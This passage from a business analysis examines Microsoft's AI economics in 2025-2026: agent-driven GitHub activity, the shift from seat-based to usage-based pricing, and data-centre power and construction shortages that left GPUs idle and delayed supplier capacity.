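GitHub itself has done even better. It has 225 million users, and Nadella said that every major coding agent runs on it. By October, agents were opening more than a third of its pull requests (proposed code changes), and the number from agents had grown sixfold in six months, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Agents have taken work away from the editor and brought more of it to GitHub, the system of record, whereas in 2024 Nadella had expected agents to put back ends at risk.

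Programming is also an unusually easy case. Stratechery pointed out that code has to run, so people can test what an AI has written and correct it. Code editors also keep no records of their own, because the code sits in ordinary files that any other program can open. A programmer can therefore try Claude Code and go back to the old editor the same day, which a company can't do with its payroll system.

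### From seats to charges for use

Vendors that charge per user would lose revenue if agents allowed their customers to employ fewer people. At Copilot's price of $30 per user per month, a company with 1,000 users pays $30,000 a month. If agents do some of the work and the company needs only 800 users, the vendor loses $6,000 a month, even though its software may be doing more. Stratechery argued that this threatened Microsoft in particular, because so much of Microsoft's pricing is based on the number of people a customer employs.

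Microsoft now charges for usage on top of the per-seat price. It made this change for GitHub Copilot in June 2026 and for Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks, in July. It is now doing the same in Dynamics 365. In customer service, where agents can answer many enquiries without a person, usage-based charges quadrupled in one quarter. Duprey reported that the number of Copilot customers paying this way rose by more than 75% in the quarter to September.

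Costs explain at least part of the change in pricing, so the new prices don't necessarily mean that seats are disappearing. An ordinary application costs the vendor very little extra each time someone uses it, whereas an agent uses computing power with every request. Kahn noted that when the model belongs to another company, Microsoft has to pay that company too. Heavy use of GitHub Copilot had been reducing Microsoft's profit margins, which improved after the price change in June.

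Seat numbers have not fallen either. The number of paid Microsoft 365 seats for businesses grew 6% in every quarter of the fiscal year to June 2026. Revenue from them grew 14% after currency effects, so customers were paying roughly 8% more for each seat. Hood said most of the new seats were for small businesses and frontline workers, who buy the cheaper versions. The seats to watch for any decline are therefore those of office staff at large companies.

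### Have companies replaced major applications?

The fear behind the sell-off was that companies would write their own software, and some are writing more of it. Microsoft reported in July that more than 2,500 customers had used Rayfin, its new toolkit for building applications with agents, and that Levi Strauss was bringing more than 1,000 specialised agents onto one platform. It did not claim that Rayfin or Levi Strauss's agents had replaced a large business application. Jose and Kahn, in their accounts of the sell-off, did not name a company that had dropped its main sales, finance or personnel system for agents or home-built software. Such cases may exist, but they are probably not common, because Salesforce's backlog for the next 12 months grew 14% in a year.

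The accounts can't settle the matter yet because they lag behind customers' decisions. Suppose a vendor sells three-year contracts and a third of them end each year. If one customer in ten leaves when its contract ends, the vendor loses only about 3% of its customers in the first year, and a modest price rise would offset the lost revenue. A company that decided to leave during the panic of February 2026 might keep paying until 2028.

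Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Reuters that the SaaSpocalypse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some people on Wall Street had expected. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expected the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres might supply enough computing power for AI coding to become a bigger threat to software companies.

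## Were chips idle for lack of powered buildings, and did the shortage last?

Brian Mulberry dates the real test of software companies to late 2027, which assumes that new data centres open on time, but many are late. A data centre needs electricity from a power station, a grid connection to carry it, a substation to lower its voltage, a building with cooling, and racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. People in the industry may call a shortage of any of these a shortage of "power". Nadella named both the supply of electricity and the speed of building near it as problems.

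### From the power station to the server

| Stage | Typical wait in the United States |
|---|---|
| New gas-fired power station | Five years or more, because turbine makers have long order books |
| Grid connection for a large site | One to seven years, depending on the region |
| Substation | Two to three years for a large transformer |
| Building and cooling | One to two years |
| Racks of servers | Months from order, then weeks to install |

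Developers work on several stages at once, so the waits overlap, but a site can't open until its slowest stage is finished. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that the biggest new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. Chips arrive much sooner, so a company that underestimates demand can correct its chip order within a year but must wait several years for the extra sites. In the meantime, it may own chips with nowhere to put them.

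Microsoft has said that each rack in its newest AI data centres, called Fairwater, draws about 140 kilowatts. Each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. If a site can take 100 megawatts from the grid, and cooling and electrical losses add 20% to what the racks use, the racks would get about 83 megawatts. That is enough for 595 racks, or roughly 43,000 GPUs. At an assumed $3 million a rack, the equipment would cost about $1.8 billion.

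Leaving chips idle is expensive at that scale. If a company writes off $1 billion of chips evenly over six years, the chips lose about $14 million of book value a month. Those in a full 100-megawatt site would lose about $25 million a month. The accounts may not show this at first, because companies usually start writing equipment off when it enters service. But the chips still become outdated, because Nvidia releases a better generation nearly every year.

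The lost rent is larger. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay IREN, a company that rents out AI computing, $9.7 billion over five years for servers in Texas. IREN expected to spend about $5.8 billion on the chips and related equipment. That comes to about $28 million of rent a month for every $1 billion of equipment, although the rent also covers the building and electricity.

### How many chips were idle?

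Nadella didn't say how many chips were idle, and Microsoft's accounts don't separate equipment in warehouses from equipment in use, so the best available guide is how much equipment it was buying. On its October 2025 results call, Microsoft (2025) reported capital spending of $34.9 billion for the quarter, about half of it on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. That is nearly $6 billion of equipment a month. If every chip waited one month between delivery and first use, Microsoft would always have about $6 billion of idle equipment, even if every building were ready.

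Some idle stock is therefore normal, and it can shrink without any new power. In the year to July 2026, Microsoft nearly halved the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use in its largest regions. Nadella was complaining about more than this ordinary delay, but nobody outside the company can tell how much more.

Microsoft was also switching on a lot of chips at the time. It had just started what it called the first large cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and it planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80% within the fiscal year. The Fairwater site in Atlanta began operating in October 2025, the month of the interview. Another Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, was due to open in 2026 and eventually reach two gigawatts, enough for about 860,000 GPUs by the arithmetic above. The day before the interview, Amy Hood told investors that Microsoft would spend more on GPUs and CPUs. Microsoft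 would have been unlikely to do that if it had a large stock of chips it didn't expect to be able to house. The idle chips were probably a small share of the total, and Microsoft probably expected to install them fairly soon.

One explanation for them is that powered sites were scarce. Hood supported this explanation on the same call, saying that for the past few years Microsoft had been "short the space or the power" rather than chips as such.

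The other explanation is that Microsoft ordered chips ahead of the sites it had contracted. In March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped about two gigawatts of planned data-centre projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. They linked the decision partly to Microsoft's choice not to host more of OpenAI's training work. Most of those projects would not have been ready by October, so keeping them wouldn't have put all the stored chips to use. But dropping them suggests that Microsoft had been planning for less demand than it got.

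The two explanations are compatible, since sites were hard to get quickly and Microsoft had given some up. Nadella's remark is good evidence that Microsoft had chips before it had powered buildings to put them in, but weaker evidence that the country was running out of electricity.

### Did the promised relief arrive?

In December 2024 Nadella was optimistic about the first half of 2025 and expected Microsoft to be in better shape going into 2026.

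| Results call | Guidance on capacity |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | More AI capacity in the first half of 2025 |
| January 2025 | Roughly in line with near-term demand by June 2025 |
| April 2025 | Some AI shortages beyond June |
| July 2025 | Short until at least December 2025 |
| October 2025 | Short until at least June 2026 |
| January and April 2026 | Demand still above supply |
| July 2026 | Demand still above supply, with no end date in the outlook |
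| October 2026 | Demand still above supply |

The expected end of the shortage moved from June 2025 to December 2025 and then to June 2026. By July 2026, Hood's outlook no longer included a date.

Microsoft opened 88 data centres in the fiscal year to June 2026, added a gigawatt in the last quarter, and said it was on course to roughly double its capacity in two years. Nadella was right that much more supply was coming, but the shortage did not ease as he had predicted because demand grew faster than supply, which he and Hood had not expected.

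Azure's growth sped up during the shortage, which looks odd for a business short of capacity. It rose from 40% in the quarter to September 2025 to 43% in the quarter to June 2026 and 48% in the quarter after that. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time, at $33.2 billion. The growth rate implies revenue of about $22.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, an increase of almost $11 billion. Analysts had forecast $32.3 billion, which Azure beat by more than $800 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*).

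Fast growth and a shortage can occur together when customers buy each new batch of capacity as soon as it is ready. Hood said this had happened in the June quarter, when engineers got more work out of existing chips and installed new ones sooner. The size of Azure's shortage also depends on how much computing Microsoft keeps for itself. In January 2026 Hood said Azure's growth, then 39%, would have passed 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

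### Why did Microsoft spend less than planned?

Microsoft had forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the quarter to September 2026, but spent $45.2 billion. A company with too little capacity would normally want to spend more. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reported Hood's explanation that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late. In the same call she said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

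A supplier's delay can lower Microsoft's reported capital spending without saving the company any money. Microsoft counts some long leases, called finance leases, as capital spending and records them when the supplier hands over the capacity. According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), some contracts for GPU computing slipped into the first half of 2027, and Microsoft cut its forecast of capital spending for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion.

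The earlier figure of $175 billion was itself a reduction, but it resulted from an accounting change. In July Microsoft had lengthened the period over which it writes off its buildings from 15 years to 25. That made more of its future data-centre leases operating leases, which it doesn't count as capital spending. Hood said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

IREN was one of the late suppliers. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, a Hong Kong newspaper article, relayed a report by The Information that IREN's project in Childress, Texas, had fallen behind while the company faced rising borrowing costs. It was unclear how much of Microsoft's shortfall came from this project. IREN already had a large grid connection at Childress from its Bitcoin mining, so electricity was probably not the main problem. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible*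 (2026) reported that the project could be delayed by further weeks or months. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reported that IREN had also moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI cloud revenue into 2027.

In Britain, Nscale, a neocloud (a company that specialises in renting out AI chips), had trouble connecting a planned data centre to the grid, and in October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of its agreement to rent the data centre. The loss could endanger Nscale's plans to list its shares, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Business Insider also used satellite images to investigate Microsoft's suppliers and found construction delays, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

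These cases support Nadella's complaint that buildings near power weren't going up fast enough more than they support the idea of a general electricity shortage. They also show that some of the neoclouds Microsoft rented from, because it couldn't build fast enough itself, couldn't build fast enough either.

Microsoft may also be getting more selective. Bloomberg reported that some of its senior executives had "buyer's remorse" about the neocloud deals, and that the company was leaving projects it considered risky while debating whether to sign new ones. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in October Nadella was dismissive of cloud companies that rely on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity", and said Microsoft would take very large orders only at the right price. If that caution spreads, it will be harder to tell whether Microsoft is short of sites or has decided not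 to pay for them.

### Was the whole industry short, and has the limit moved?

Microsoft's largest competitors described similar problems in early 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company was earning money from AI capacity as fast as it could install it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected the company to be short of supply all year, and named power, land and supply chains among his worries. Meta has no comparable cloud business, but its finance chief, Susan Li, expected it to be short of computing capacity for much of the year, until more of its own data centres opened.

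These companies have reasons to talk up demand, since they are asking shareholders to accept such large spending. Herrera put the combined capital spending expected in 2026 from Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion. Meta alone may spend $145 billion, and its quarterly free cash flow, the cash left after expenses and investment, has turned negative. A company with no use for the capacity would be unlikely to keep spending at that rate, though all four could be overestimating future demand.

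Outside evidence also points to limits on power and construction:

- PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C., held an auction in December 2025 to secure generating capacity for 2027 and 2028. It fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target, the equivalent of 66 sites of 100 megawatts.
- The Australian data-centre company NEXTDC removed about A$140 million of contracts from its forecast for fiscal 2027 when work on a power line stalled, according to Second Order by TKN's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026).
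- The research group Epoch AI was tracking 96 of the largest AI sites in November 2026, of which 76 were operating and 20 were under construction. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) set those figures beside a Gallup poll in which 71% of US adults opposed an AI data centre in their area.

The poll matters because local opposition can stop a site that has both funding and a grid connection. In *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase*, Vincent (2026) listed the right to build, along with capital and power, as a condition for further growth.

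Component prices have become a problem too. Hood said that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the September 2026 quarter went on short-lived assets and that the total included higher memory and storage costs, according to Yicai's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). A year earlier the share was about half, and in the June quarter it was two thirds. Quarterly spending on these assets therefore rose over the year from about $17 billion to about $34 billion.

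The number of data centres Microsoft opened suggests that it had partly solved its building problem and was now filling the buildings with chips. But prices had risen, so $34 billion bought less equipment than it would have a year earlier, and the change in lease accounting raised the share spent on chips by removing some buildings from the total. The rise in that share from a half to two thirds is better evidence because it came before the accounting change.

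The shortage of powered buildings continued, and other constraints added to it. In late 2025 Microsoft mainly lacked finished buildings for chips it already owned. A year later it was also waiting for other companies' buildings, some of those companies were struggling with the cost of debt, and memory had become more expensive for everyone. Powered buildings were still the bottleneck with the clearest effect on Microsoft's results.

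### Will there be too much computing?

Jensen Huang's and Sam Altman's forecasts from October 2025 conflict less than they seem to. Huang saw almost no chance of a surplus before late 2027 or 2028, while Altman was sure one would come but set no firm date. Huang's forecast was still holding up in July 2026, when Hood said that demand exceeded supply to a "relatively extreme" degree and pointed to prices on the spot market, where customers rent computing at short notice.

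Altman also told BG2 that it makes little sense to discuss demand for computing without a price. If the cost of a given amount of machine intelligence fell a hundredfold, he said, people would use much more than a hundred times as much. On that view, cheaper computing would increase demand, and a surplus would not last long. He may be right about usage, but falling prices could still bankrupt the owners of the chips. A company that borrowed to buy GPUs at today's prices needs today's rental rates to repay the loan, even if every chip is in use.

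Much of the expected demand also comes from very few customers. Microsoft's commercial backlog grew 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Three months later the total backlog was $677 billion, according to Microsoft. One flat quarter doesn't mean much, because large contracts arrive irregularly. But if OpenAI's revenue disappointed, Microsoft could have spare capacity even while its other customers were growing.

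Microsoft thinks it could cope if demand weakened. Hood argued that chips and servers, its largest cost, have fairly short lead times, so it could slow purchases and fill its buildings later. IREN and other neoclouds have less room to do this, because many have borrowed heavily and depend on a few contracts. On the same call, Nadella said everyone was reading about 1873, the year an American railway boom ended in a financial panic. He expected ups and downs in AI too, but thought the long-term direction was clear.
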